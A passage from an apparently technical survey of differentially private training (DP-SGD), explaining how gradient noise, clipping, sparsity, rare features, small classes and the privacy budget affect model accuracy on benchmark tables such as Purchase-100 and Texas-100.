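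If a badly predicted record is in the batch and clipping shortens its gradient to norm C, the step raises the score of its true class by about √k · ηC/B. This signal is 1/σ times the noise for any values of p and k.

Over T steps, the record appears in about qT batches, while the noise grows by a factor of √T. The ratio of a record's own contribution to the noise in its score is therefore at most about q√T/σ. For σ well above 1, this is also the formula for μ, the measure of privacy loss, because the guarantee limits how much the model can learn from any one record. With the values inferred earlier for Chen and Pattabiraman's run at ε = 4, the ratio would be about 0.85 in a linear model. To predict well, such a model has to rely on what a record has in common with others, whose gradients push the same weights in the same direction.

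Song, Steinke and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent*, proved a general result of this kind. It covers generalised linear models (GLMs), in which the loss on a record depends on the parameters only through a single score ⟨θ, x⟩. Two-class logistic regression is an example. They consider a convex loss with per-sample gradients of length at most L, and noisy gradient descent on the full dataset, starting from zero. After n²ε² steps with a suitable learning rate, the expected excess training loss is at most

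L · ‖θ*‖ · √(1 + 2r · ln(1/δ)) / (nε).

Here θ* is the part of the best parameter vector that affects the training records' scores, and r is the rank of the data, the number of linearly independent columns. An empty column or an exact copy of another column doesn't raise r, and r can't exceed n or p.

The proof works because every gradient in such a model is a multiple of a record. Without noise, the parameters would stay in the r-dimensional space that the records span. Song and colleagues track the distance to the optimum only within that space, where the squared length of the noise is r times its variance per coordinate instead of p times.

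This doesn't contradict the bound of Bassily and colleagues, because Song and colleagues don't confine the parameters to a ball. Under that constraint, noise in useless directions can do harm because it pushes the parameters outside the ball, and pulling them back shrinks the useful weights too. DP-SGD as normally used has no such constraint.

Song and colleagues illustrated the theorem with Cod-RNA, a table of RNA sequences with 59,535 training records, eight features and two classes. They added a constant feature and appended columns of zeros until there were 50,000 features. They trained logistic regression for 10 epochs with batches of 250 and σ = 0.63, which gave ε ≈ 5, and tuned the learning rate for each number of features. Accuracy stayed the same as the columns were added, although the noise vector was about 75 times as long with 50,000 features as with nine.

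The derivation above guarantees this result, since the weights of empty columns never affect a score or a gradient. In the same experiment, Song and colleagues also tried noise with a random direction and a Gamma-distributed length, which can give privacy with δ = 0 for a single step. The typical length of this noise grows in proportion to p, so the noise in each coordinate grows like √p, and accuracy fell as they added columns. Gaussian noise avoids this because the noise on each weight doesn't depend on the number of weights.

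### Clipping and many classes

With clipping, the rank-based bound still holds for generalised linear models, but for a different loss. Song and colleagues show that clipping in these models is equivalent to replacing the original loss with another convex loss that grows only linearly where the original gradient exceeds the clipping threshold. The parameters that minimise this new loss may be a poor solution to the original problem, as in the clipping examples above.

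The theorem doesn't cover a softmax layer with three or more classes, because such a layer has several scores per record. Song and colleagues prove that its clipped gradients can't be the gradients of any ordinary loss function. The theorem therefore gives no rank-based guarantee for clipped training on Purchase-100 or Texas-100. The calculation of the noise in a score still applies, since it doesn't assume convexity or a particular number of classes.

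### Why hidden layers are harder

Empty columns are harmless in deeper networks too, for the same reason as in a linear model. In the Texas-100 network with two hidden layers, a record with 100 active features uses at most 117,000 of the 1.67 million parameters. The noise on those parameters has a length of 0.34C, compared with 1.3C for the noise on all the parameters.

The later layers don't benefit from sparse records, however, because their inputs are the outputs of hidden units, many of which are non-zero for any given record. If half of 256 hidden units have an output of about 1, the next layer receives as much noise as a linear model would for a record with 128 active features. Making the hidden layer four times as wide would double that noise if the outputs stayed the same size.

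A more serious problem is that noise in the first layer changes the inputs to later layers. Noise can't alter a linear model's features, but at every training step it shifts a network's hidden units, which act as learned features. The gradients then no longer stay in a fixed space, so Song and colleagues' proof no longer applies.

Curvature gives a better measure than p of how much the noise matters in a network. If noise with standard deviation τ is added to every parameter, it raises the loss on average by about

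½τ² · tr(H),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures along all p coordinates. (The formula assumes that the noise is small.) A million parameters along which the loss is flat add nothing to this sum. For the softmax layer, the sum is less than k for every record, which again doesn't depend on p. Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *Privacy for Free in the Overparameterized Regime*, cite a 2022 result by Ma and colleagues that replaces p with a bound on this total curvature.

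Bombari and Mondelli also tested the effect of size by training networks with one hidden layer, of varying width, on 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, using full-batch private gradient descent. Accuracy rose until the network had about 100,000 parameters and then stayed level up to about 10 million. They cite a 2022 study by De and colleagues in which larger networks did better on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet after careful tuning, without any public data. These results are evidence against the idea that more parameters always hurt accuracy.

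The number of records mattered more in their experiments. With the width fixed at 1,000 units, the accuracy of private training was very low for small training sets and approached that of ordinary training as the number of records grew. Their explanation is that the accuracy of ordinary training levels off after a certain number of records, and further records help offset the noise in private training.

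They prove a version of this for networks whose first layer is random and frozen, trained with a squared loss. For n between d and d^(3/2), and with enough parameters, the difference between the private and the ordinary test loss is at most of the order of

d/(nε) + √(d/n) + √(n/d^(3/2)),

apart from logarithmic factors. The bound contains the number of input features d but not p. MNIST has 784 pixels per image, so their experiment used about 64 records per input. Texas-100, with 6,170 features and 15,000 training records, has 2.4. The second term is then 0.64, so even in a model that fits the theorem's assumptions, the bound would promise very little at that size.

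### Data in which every column counts

The rank-based bound is useful only if the rank is small. A column that is non-zero for a single customer can raise the rank by one, as can a column that splits the customers in half. A table with 6,170 distinct columns could have a rank close to 6,170, even if a few hundred directions contained nearly all the useful information.

Bombari, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Private Linear Regression with Optimal Rates*, studied data at the opposite extreme from the padded Cod-RNA table. Their data are well-conditioned, which means that the records vary by a similar amount in every direction, so no direction can be ignored. With γ = d/n, they show that the best achievable error is of the order of

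γ + γ²/ρ²,

where a larger ρ means weaker privacy. For a single Gaussian release, ρ is the same as μ. The privacy term grows with the square of the number of features, so here dimension clearly matters, even for a linear model.

In typical experiments, γ is 0.03 for Purchase-100 and 0.41 for Texas-100. If both tables were well-conditioned, the privacy term would be almost 190 times as large for Texas-100 at the same ρ. The measured accuracy losses differ by far less. The comparison is loose because these losses come from classification, not regression, but it suggests that Texas-100 has far fewer important directions than columns. This is plausible for hospital codes, many of which are rare or tend to occur together.

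### Gradients with few non-zero entries

A record with few active features also has a gradient with few non-zero entries, at least in the first layer. *Differentially Private Optimization with Sparse Gradients* (Ghazi, Guzmán and colleagues, 2024) works out how much a private algorithm can gain from this. Its motivating example is models with embedding tables, which store a separate row of parameters for each category, such as each product in a shop. A record affects only the rows for its own categories.

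Let s be the largest number of non-zero entries in any record's gradient. The positions can differ from record to record. Ghazi and colleagues first consider how accurately a private algorithm can estimate the average of n such gradients. They find three regimes, apart from constant and small logarithmic factors:

| Number of records n | Best possible error, relative to the maximum gradient length |
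|---|---|
| Below √(s · ln(1/δ))/ε | Constant, so the estimate is useless |
| Between the two limits | (s · ln(1/δ))^(1/4) / √(nε) |
| Above p · √(ln(1/δ)) / (ε√s) | √(p · ln(1/δ)) / (nε) |

In the middle regime, the error depends on s but hardly on p. In the last regime, the error is the same as for dense gradients, because with that many records the ordinary method works just as well. Ghazi and colleagues obtain similar rates for training with convex losses, with an extra factor of (ln p)^(1/4) in the middle regime. For non-convex losses, they show that the gradient can be brought close to zero at a slower rate that also hardly depends on p.

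The next table evaluates the formulas at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, omitting constant factors. It assumes 25 active features per record for Purchase-100 and 100 for Texas-100. The last row is a made-up embedding model.

| Model | p | s | n | Range of n where sparsity helps | Dense rate | Sparse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100, softmax layer | 60,000 | 2,500 | 20,000 | 170 to 4,100 | 0.042 | 0.092 |
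| Texas-100, softmax layer | 617,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 340 to 21,000 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Texas-100, two hidden layers of 256 | 1.67 million | 117,000 | 15,000 | 1,200 to 17,000 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Embedding model | 100 million | 1,000 | 1 million | 110 to 11 million | 0.034 | 0.010 |

The best possible error is the smaller of the two rates. Sparsity reduces the error by more than two thirds for the embedding model but makes little or no difference for the benchmark tables. The extra logarithmic factor for training could cancel the small gains on Texas-100.

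One reason is a large number of classes. In a softmax layer with 100 classes, a record with 100 active features has a non-zero gradient for every class at each of those features, which makes 10,000 non-zero entries. Hidden layers add tens of thousands more, however sparse the record is.

Larger budgets reduce the benefit further. The theory assumes that ε is at most 1. If its formulas still hold roughly at ε = 4, the upper limit for the Texas-100 softmax layer falls from 21,000 records to about 5,200. The usual training set of 15,000 records would then be in the last regime, where sparse gradients have no advantage over dense ones.

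Standard DP-SGD adds noise to all p coordinates and uses the result unchanged, so its gradient error follows the dense rate, not the sparse one. One method from Ghazi and colleagues adds the same kind of noise, then moves the noisy average to the nearest point whose entries have absolute values adding up to at most L√s, where L is the maximum gradient length. An average of sparse gradients should lie within that limit. The squared error is then at most 2L√s times the largest noise value. Among 1.67 million noise values, the largest is only about 5 standard deviations, whereas the length of the whole noise vector is about 1,300 standard deviations.

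This correction biases the gradient, and the bias would build up during training. Ghazi and colleagues reduce this bias by combining estimates from batches of random size. Their method also requires knowing s in advance, which they consider the main practical obstacle.

A more accurate gradient may not make predictions more accurate, though, because in a linear model most of the error that this method removes is in weights that don't affect the prediction for a given record. Standard DP-SGD can therefore fall far short of the sparse rate and still produce good scores.

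Sparse records don't remove the difficulty altogether, as the hard examples in both theories show. Song and colleagues prove that their rank-based bound is nearly the best possible, using records with at most one non-zero feature each. Ghazi and colleagues build their hard datasets from blocks of records, with no feature non-zero in more than one block. In both cases, only a small share of the records provides information about any one weight, but DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise to every weight.

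## Why rare features and small classes lose most

DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise to every weight at every step, but the useful gradient on a weight may come from thousands of records or from only ten. The noise therefore does more harm when fewer records push a weight in the same direction.

### The signal on a single weight

Take a feature that is non-zero in m of the n training records, and one of the weights attached to it. Each step samples about q·m of those records. If each contributes a clipped gradient of at most g on this weight, the step's sum contains a signal of at most q·m·g and noise with standard deviation σC. Over T steps the signal adds up to at most T·q·m·g, while the noise grows only to √T·σC. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore at most

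q · m · g · √T / (σC).

The learning rate and the division by B affect signal and noise equally, so they cancel out.

In a softmax layer, a badly predicted record with k active features has a clipped gradient of about C/√k on each weight that links one of those features to its true class. With 100 active features, this gradient, g, is 0.1C. The table uses this value with q = 0.05 and T = 1,000, as in the earlier noise calculations. These settings give an ε of about 67 at σ = 0.5 and about 5 at σ = 1.7. The last column shows the chance that noise leaves a weight that started at zero with the wrong sign.

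| Records with the feature (m) | Highest ratio at σ = 0.5 | Highest ratio at σ = 1.7 | Chance of the wrong sign at σ = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 46% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 18% |
| 100 | 32 | 9.3 | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 316 | 93 | practically 0 |

When only ten records have a feature, about 60% of the batches contain none of them, but the feature's weight still receives full noise in those batches. Hospital data, such as the MIMIC-III table described earlier, have many features that are about this rare.

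The privacy budget limits this ratio to at most μ·m·g/C, because the formula for μ contains e^(1/σ²) − 1 where the squared ratio has 1/σ², and the exponential term is always larger. With g = 0.1C, the signal can match the noise only if at least about 37 records push the weight the same way at ε = 1, about 11 at ε = 4, or about 6 at ε = 8. Under the bell-curve description of DP-SGD, changing the batch size, training length or learning rate cannot lower these numbers.

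### Why the real ratio is lower

The bound assumes that all m records belong to the same class. Suppose instead that 1,000 customers bought a product and 20 of them belong to a particular class, compared with the 10 expected by chance. At the start of training, the model gives each of 100 classes a probability of 1%. Each of the 20 buyers in the class pushes the product's weight for that class up by 0.99, and each of the other 980 pushes it down by 0.01. The net push is 19.8 − 9.8 = 10, about the same as from ten buyers who all belong to the class. A common feature can therefore have as weak a signal as a rare one if it is only loosely related to the class.

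For a record with 100 active features, the noise in the score is ten times the noise on one weight. A single feature with a ratio of 3.2 therefore shifts the score by only about a third of the score's noise, so the model needs many such features that shift the score toward the same class.

The bound also assumes that g keeps its full size throughout training. In practice, g shrinks once the model predicts the records well, but noise is still added at every step. In a network with hidden layers, the clipped gradient also includes components for the later layers' weights, which leaves less of its length for any one input weight.

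Rare features add to the accuracy drop only if the non-private model can use them. A diagnosis code that appears in 15 hospital stays, spread over several procedures, may not help the non-private model much either. This could be one reason Texas-100 loses less accuracy than Purchase-100 despite having ten times as many columns.

### Small classes

The same calculation applies to every weight of a small class. With 10,000 training records and 100 classes, the average class has 100 records, but class sizes vary and some classes have far fewer. In one random sample of 10,000 purchase records, some classes had fewer than 30.

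If a third of a 30-record class bought a product, only ten records increase the weight between that product and the class. At σ = 1.7, the ratio is then at most 0.9, compared with 9.3 for a class of 300 records with the same buying habits. All the records help the model learn how common each class is, so it can learn the class sizes long before it learns what distinguishes the small classes. When the feature weights are too noisy to be useful, the best guess is a common class.

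Small classes can't account for the whole loss in plain accuracy. Forty classes of 30 records each would make up 12% of a 10,000-record dataset. Even if DP-SGD got all of those records wrong and the ordinary model got them all right, accuracy would fall by 12 points. Purchase-100 loses about 27 points at ε = 4, so larger classes probably lose accuracy too.

The usual remedies for small classes work poorly with differential privacy. One is to copy the small class's records. *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance* (Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues, 2024) shows that this multiplies the privacy budget by the number of times each record appears. Expanding a class from 30 to 300 records makes each original record appear ten times, so a method with ε = 0.8 per record now has ε = 8.

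Another remedy is to give the small class a larger weight in the loss. DP-SGD allows this, but a weight of 10 makes the gradients ten times longer before clipping, which then shortens any that exceed C to length C. Gradients that were already longer than C without the weight are therefore the same after clipping. Rosenblatt and colleagues tested a class-weighted neural network on two-class tables. It did well without privacy but poorly with DP-SGD. They used default training settings, so better tuning might have helped.

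### Clipping and noise together

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed that DP-SGD lowers accuracy more for small classes and groups. In their most detailed experiment, they cut the number of handwritten eights in MNIST from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits at about 6,000 each. They trained a small image network with C = 1 and σ = 0.8, which gave ε = 6.2.

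The ordinary network recognized 97% of the eights and 99% of the twos. With DP-SGD, which combines clipping and noise, accuracy fell by one point on the twos, to 98%, and by 20 points on the eights, to 77%. Clipping alone and noise alone each lowered accuracy on the eights by only four points, to 93%.

The lengths of the gradients help explain this. A batch of 256 contained only two or three eights. With noise but no clipping, the eights' average gradient stayed long enough to outweigh the noise. With clipping but no noise, its length started at 116 and fell below 20 after 50 epochs, so the network was still learning to recognize eights. With both, the length rose to 170 and was still 110 after 60 epochs. Clipping had reduced the eights' influence to about the size of the noise, and longer training didn't close the gap. With only 50 eights, the network failed to learn the digit at any budget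 below 10.

The standard tables have even fewer records per class, averaging at most 200 in Chen and Pattabiraman's experiments. The comparison is imperfect because the image model was trained on nine much larger classes alongside the eights, and images differ from tables in other ways.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov saw a similar pattern with rare words. They trained a next-word model on posts by 80,000 Reddit users, with a privacy budget above 10. The private and ordinary models were both about 18% accurate, but the private model used a smaller vocabulary and did worse for users whose posts contained 500 to 1,000 different words. Very common words account for most correct predictions, so the loss on rare words hardly affected overall accuracy.

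*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound on each class's error for a simple two-layer network. In the bound, the signal is proportional to the number of records in the class and to the share of the gradient that remains after clipping, but the noise doesn't shrink when the class is small. This matches the calculation for a single weight.

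They also argue that atypical records lose more than typical ones, because a model has to learn them from details that few other records share. Their theory compares only upper bounds on the two errors, so it doesn't prove that the errors themselves differ in the same way. But in their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, private models were clearly less accurate on atypical images, while ordinary models did about equally well on both kinds.

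### Unequal losses on tables

Most evidence of unequal losses comes from images and text, and often from private models with settings chosen for non-private training. In *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) used five tables about people and tuned the private models separately from the non-private ones. Each table had two classes, such as income above or below $50,000. They used AUC to measure how well the models told the two classes apart for each combination of sex and race.

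The table below shows the difference in AUC between the best-served and worst-served groups. The tuned private models used ε = 5 for the final training run and an estimated ε = 27 in total, including the search for settings. The untuned private models used the full ε = 27 for training.

| Table | Ordinary model | DP-SGD, ordinary model's settings | DP-SGD, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
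| ACS Income | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| ACS Employment | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| LSAC (bar exam) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| COMPAS (re-arrest) | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Compared with ordinary training, tuned DP-SGD reduced the gap between groups on three tables and increased it on two. Overall AUC fell by less than 0.04 on every table. DP-SGD therefore doesn't always widen the gap, and poor settings probably exaggerated the effect in some earlier experiments.

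Demelius, Kowald and colleagues examined the same question in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), using four tabular and two image datasets at ε = 5. Without separate tuning, DP-SGD significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on Adult, COMPAS and both image datasets. Tuning improved overall accuracy on all six datasets but narrowed the accuracy gap on only three, all of them tabular. It removed the effect of DP-SGD entirely only on COMPAS. Tuning the clipping norm alone didn't reliably help. They also found that a wider accuracy gap doesn't always come with a wider AUC gap, which may explain part of the disagreement with Santana de Oliveira and colleagues.

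These results may not carry over to tables with 100 classes. When a model predicts income, much of what it learns from a large group about education or occupation also applies to a small one. A small class in Purchase-100 benefits less from the other classes, because the model has to learn what distinguishes that class from them.

Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, used data closer to the standard benchmarks. They rebuilt the purchase table with 108 products, 152,369 customers and 20 classes, the smallest of which was 1.5% the size of the largest. They trained private logistic regression on the real records and ordinary classifiers on synthetic records from three generative models. With two of the generators, the classifiers missed many more records from small classes even when the generators had no privacy protection, so privacy can't be the only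 reason small classes do badly there.

They also tested Adult and a two-class table of Texas hospital stays from 2013. As ε decreased, private logistic regression lost more precision on the smaller class (precision is the share of predictions for a class that are correct). But this method adds noise to the training objective instead of the gradients, and the hospital table had only 12 attributes.

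The DP-SGD results for Purchase-100 and Texas-100 discussed so far don't include accuracy by class. The arithmetic and the image experiments make it likely that small classes lose the most on these tables too, but this is an inference. Measuring an existing private model's accuracy by class size would be enough to check it.

### Feldman's argument for memorization

Part of the loss on rare records may be unavoidable for any private method. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considers data with many subpopulations, such as species within the class "bird". In a long-tailed dataset, a few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so some appear only once in the training data.

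Suppose a model can't infer the label of the only record of its kind in the training data from the other records. Memorizing that label helps with future cases if the record's subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all cases, where n is the number of training records, but it is useless if the record is an outlier that will never recur. The training data can't distinguish these two kinds of record, so the most accurate model has to memorize both.

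Feldman proves that each single record whose label the model gets wrong adds at least

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

to the expected error, compared with the best possible model. Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation, and τ₁ is the expected frequency of one that has appeared exactly once. In one example, there are 50,000 records and 50,000 subpopulations, and the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Then τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the records are the only ones from their subpopulation. With ten classes, a model that doesn't fit these records loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

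Groups with less data lose more accuracy. In another of Feldman's examples, a limit on memorization equivalent to ε = 1.8 lowers accuracy by 1.5 points for a group with 50,000 records and by 3.5 points for an otherwise identical group with 10,000.

According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), later experiments supported the theory on images and text, but it is unclear how well the theory applies to more typical datasets.

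### What any private method must lose

Differential privacy limits memorization by limiting how much one record can change the model's predictions. If 100 labels are equally likely, a model trained without the record guesses its label correctly 1% of the time. Feldman's theorem implies that training on the record can raise that rate to at most e^ε · 1% + δ. This limit reaches 100% at about ε = 4.6, so for larger budgets the theorem no longer implies any loss.

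The bell-curve description gives a stricter limit for DP-SGD. If j records from a subpopulation share a label that the model can't infer from other data, the model's probability of predicting that label correctly is at most Φ(jμ − 2.33). The table shows both limits for δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Budget ε | One record, Feldman's limit | One record, bell-curve limit | Three records, bell-curve limit | Five records, bell-curve limit |
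|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2% | 6% | 16% |
| 4 | 55% | 8% | 67% | 99% |
| 8 | none | 25% | above 99% | practically 100% |

At ε = 4 or 8, a method with this guarantee has to get most single records of this kind wrong, but the guarantee hardly limits accuracy for groups of five.

A simple private method comes close to these limits if each record's subpopulation is known in advance. It counts the labels in each subpopulation, adds noise with standard deviation 1.08 to every count, and predicts the label with the highest noisy count. Each record changes only one count, so the method satisfies ε = 4. With five matching records and 100 possible labels, it predicts correctly about 97% of the time.

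DP-SGD uses the same five records less efficiently than the vote does. The vote applies a record's whole influence to one count, for a signal-to-noise ratio of 4.6. In a linear model trained with DP-SGD, a record with 100 active features spreads its clipped gradient over all of them. If the five records share only one informative feature, the ratio on that feature's weight is at most 0.46, a tenfold difference that comes from the method rather than the privacy guarantee.

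The comparison favours the vote, because a real model has to learn which features matter, and doing that privately also reduces accuracy. Still, the limits on memorization don't explain why a class with dozens or hundreds of records would lose much accuracy at ε = 4 or 8.

### Memorization on the benchmark tables

Feldman defines the memorization of a record as how much training on it raises the probability of predicting its label correctly. Averaged over all records, this is almost exactly the expected gap between training and test accuracy. Chen and Pattabiraman found smaller gaps with DP-SGD at ε = 4, so DP-SGD greatly reduced memorization on all three tables.

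A large reduction in memorization doesn't mean that the lost memorization caused the accuracy drop. Memorization fell less on Purchase-100 than on Texas-100, but test accuracy fell more.

SELENA, the defence by Tang and colleagues, is a better test. Its design should let it memorize few labels, and it lost at most 4.4 points of accuracy in Chen and Pattabiraman's experiments. It combines 25 networks, which can itself improve accuracy and may have offset part of the loss from not memorizing. Unless that offset was large, lost memorization explains only a small part of the accuracy that DP-SGD loses at ε = 4.

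## Why accuracy changes so fast with the budget

Accuracy under DP-SGD often rises steeply over a narrow range of budgets and then hardly changes. Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) give a clear example on shopping data in *Adversary Instantiation*, for which they trained private models to attack. Their purchase table has the usual 600 binary columns but only 10 classes. They trained a three-layer network on 18,000 records with a clipping norm of 0.05 and tested it on another 1,000. They also trained small image networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

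| Data (10 classes each) | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 37% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| MNIST | 95% | 96% | 97% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 53% | 55% | 56% | 59% |

On the purchase data, raising the budget from ε = 1 to ε = 2 adds 45 points of accuracy, and raising it from 2 to 10 adds only 8 more. With 1,000 test records, chance could explain the 2-point difference between ε = 4 and ε = 10, but not the 45-point gain. The image networks' accuracy doesn't rise steeply anywhere in this range, so the budget at which a steep rise occurs depends on the task.

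The 37% may be lower than necessary, because Nasr and colleagues tried four noise multipliers between 0.5 and 1 and chose among them based on measured privacy leakage, not accuracy.

### How noise becomes error

A loss with a single parameter θ shows how noise in the gradient turns into error in the finished model. Let the loss be ½hθ², with its minimum at 0 and curvature h, so the gradient is hθ. DP-SGD adds noise with standard deviation s = σC/B to the average gradient. If clipping has no effect, one step is

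θ ← (1 − ηh) · θ − η · noise.

Each step shrinks the existing error by the factor 1 − ηh and adds fresh noise with variance η²s². The variance v of θ settles where the two balance:

v = (1 − ηh)² · v + η²s², so v ≈ ηs²/(2h)

for a small learning rate η. The average loss above the minimum is ½hv, or

ηs²/4 = ησ²C²/(4B²).

In a model with many parameters, each direction that has had time to settle adds this amount. Flat directions settle slowly and add less, and the weights of an empty column add nothing.

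The excess loss is proportional to σ², so halving the noise removes three quarters of it. The speed of convergence depends on the factor 1 − ηh, which doesn't contain σ, so noise raises the loss at which training settles without slowing convergence.

For small budgets, σ is roughly proportional to 1/ε. Nishikawa, Takakura and Hasegawa (2026), in *Escaping Iterative Parameter-Space Noise*, restate the rule from Abadi and colleagues, which is, up to a constant,

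σ = q · √(T · ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The excess loss then falls in proportion to 1/ε². If it is 100 units at ε = 1, it is 25 at ε = 2, about 6 at ε = 4, and 1 at ε = 10. The first doubling removes 75 units, more than all later increases combined.

The dependence on σ² also holds for models with many parameters. *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues, 2025) derives the expected loss for linear regression with about as many features as records, assuming a single pass through the data and no clipping. The equation combines the loss of noise-free training, the effect of sampling records and the effect of privacy noise. It is linear, so the extra loss from privacy noise is exactly proportional to σ².

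### Sign-based updates depend less on the budget

In *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (2026), Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues proved a similar result for a much wider class of losses. They approximate training by a stochastic differential equation, which describes a point moving down the gradient in continuous time while noise perturbs it. When only the noise level changes, their bound on DP-SGD's final error grows like 1/ε² as ε shrinks.

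DP-SignSGD computes the same noisy gradient as DP-SGD but uses only the sign of each entry. Every parameter moves up or down by exactly η, so even very large noise can't move it far in one step. Training is slower, though, because when the noise is much larger than the gradient, the sign is right only slightly more than half the time. On the quadratic loss, the average step towards the minimum is then about 0.8 · ηhθ/s. This balances the random steps at an excess loss of about 0.3 · ηs, so the error is proportional to σ rather than σ², and therefore to 1/ε.

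| | DP-SGD | DP-SignSGD |
|---|---|---|
| Final error with fixed settings | Like 1/ε² | Like 1/ε |
| Speed of training with fixed settings | Independent of ε | Proportional to ε |
| Best learning rate | Proportional to ε | Independent of ε |
| Squared gradient length after retuning | Like 1/ε | Like 1/ε |

The last two rows show that much of the contrast comes from the learning rate η. For DP-SGD, the bound on the squared gradient length has a term for unfinished training, proportional to 1/η, and a term for noise, proportional to η/ε², where ε is the privacy budget. Their sum is smallest when η is proportional to ε, and both terms are then proportional to 1/ε. A researcher who tunes DP-SGD at one budget and reuses the settings at a smaller one therefore loses more accuracy than necessary.

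Two sets of results on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) used DP-SGD settings tuned at ε = 8. Accuracy was 57% at that budget and about half that, 30%, at ε = 1. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) lists De and colleagues' best results as 81.4% at ε = 8 and 56.4% at ε = 1, so accuracy at the smaller budget was more than two thirds of that at the larger one. The two sets of results also come from different networks, so tuning may not explain all of the difference.

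At fixed settings, whether DP-SGD or DP-SignSGD does better depends on the budget and the batch size. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues find that DP-SignSGD always has the lower error bound if the random error from sampling a batch is large. Otherwise, DP-SGD does better above some critical ε. On film reviews, this critical value fell from about 1.1 to 0.8 as they raised the batch size from 48 to 80.

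They use DP-SignSGD as a simple stand-in for DP-Adam, a popular method that scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. DP-Adam followed the same pattern in their tests, but it doesn't always beat DP-SGD. On CIFAR-100 with batches of 2,048, *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (2026) reports 21.3% accuracy for DP-SGD and 14.3% for DP-Adam at ε = 2, and DP-Adam was still behind at ε = 6. This fits the theory, which favours DP-SGD at large batches and moderate budgets, but poor tuning of DP-Adam could produce the same gap.

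### Limits of the 1/ε² result

The theory of Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues assumes a smooth loss and a small learning rate. Its 1/ε² bound on the loss also requires that the gradient be small only where the loss is close to its minimum. The theory further assumes that per-sample gradients scatter evenly in all directions around the true gradient, and this assumption fits sparse tables worst. Under this assumption, clipped gradients still point in the right direction on average, so clipping slows training but adds no bias. However, the gradients of a 100-class softmax layer scatter very unevenly early in training.

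One of their experiments used data unusually similar to the tables discussed here. They trained logistic regression on 246,092 sentences from the programming forum Stack Overflow, with 10,000 features and 500 possible tags. The final loss followed the predicted 1/ε² curve for DP-SGD and a 1/ε curve for DP-SignSGD and DP-Adam.

This experiment is better evidence for how accuracy depends on σ than for how it depends on ε. In all eight runs εσ = 0.424, so the budgets come from the small-budget rule, not from a privacy accountant. At σ = 0.1 the rule gives ε = 4.2. But each record takes part in about 50 steps, and with so little noise each step adds roughly 40 to the privacy loss. A proper calculation would put ε in the thousands.

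### Picking the highest of 100 scores

A small change in loss can cause a large change in accuracy, because a prediction is either right or wrong. A model predicts the class with the highest score, so noise lowers accuracy only when it raises a wrong class's score above the right one's.

Suppose that noise with standard deviation s affects each class's score independently, as in a linear model where each class has its own weights. Without noise, the correct class has the highest score by a margin m. With two classes, m = s is enough for 76% accuracy. With 100 classes, the correct class must outscore 99 others, and the largest of their noise draws is 2.5s on average and exceeds 3s about one time in eight.

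The table gives the share of correct predictions when every rival is the same distance behind.

| Margin | 2 classes | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1s | 76% | 34% | 8% |
| 2s | 92% | 67% | 32% |
| 3s | 98% | 90% | 68% |
| 4s | 99.8% | 98% | 91% |

Halving the noise turns a margin of 2s into one of 4s. This raises accuracy by 8 points with two classes, from 92% to almost 100%, and by 59 points with 100 classes. A task with many classes therefore fails at a noise level where a two-class task still works, and its accuracy changes much faster around that level.

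Results on the purchase data suggest the same thing. At ε = 4, Nasr and colleagues reached 88% accuracy with 10 classes, while Chen and Pattabiraman reached 54% with 100 classes and a similar number of records. But the 10-class table has 1,800 training records per class and the 100-class table has only 200, so the weights of the 10-class model also receive a stronger signal. The 100-class task is harder even without privacy, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

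Real curves are usually less steep than the table suggests. For most records, only a few wrong classes score close to the correct one, and the margins vary, so some predictions recover at small budgets and others only at large ones. *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* reports that DP-SGD's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose only from 21.3% to 27.5% between ε = 2 and ε = 6. In De and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 rose from 65.9% to 78.8% over the same range. The 100-class model is much less accurate, as expected from the argument above, but its accuracy rises gradually.

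### Where the curve flattens

At larger budgets, σ falls much more slowly than 1/ε, so the excess loss no longer falls as 1/ε². Clipping bias doesn't shrink with σ, so at a fixed clipping norm it can keep accuracy below the baseline even when little noise is left.

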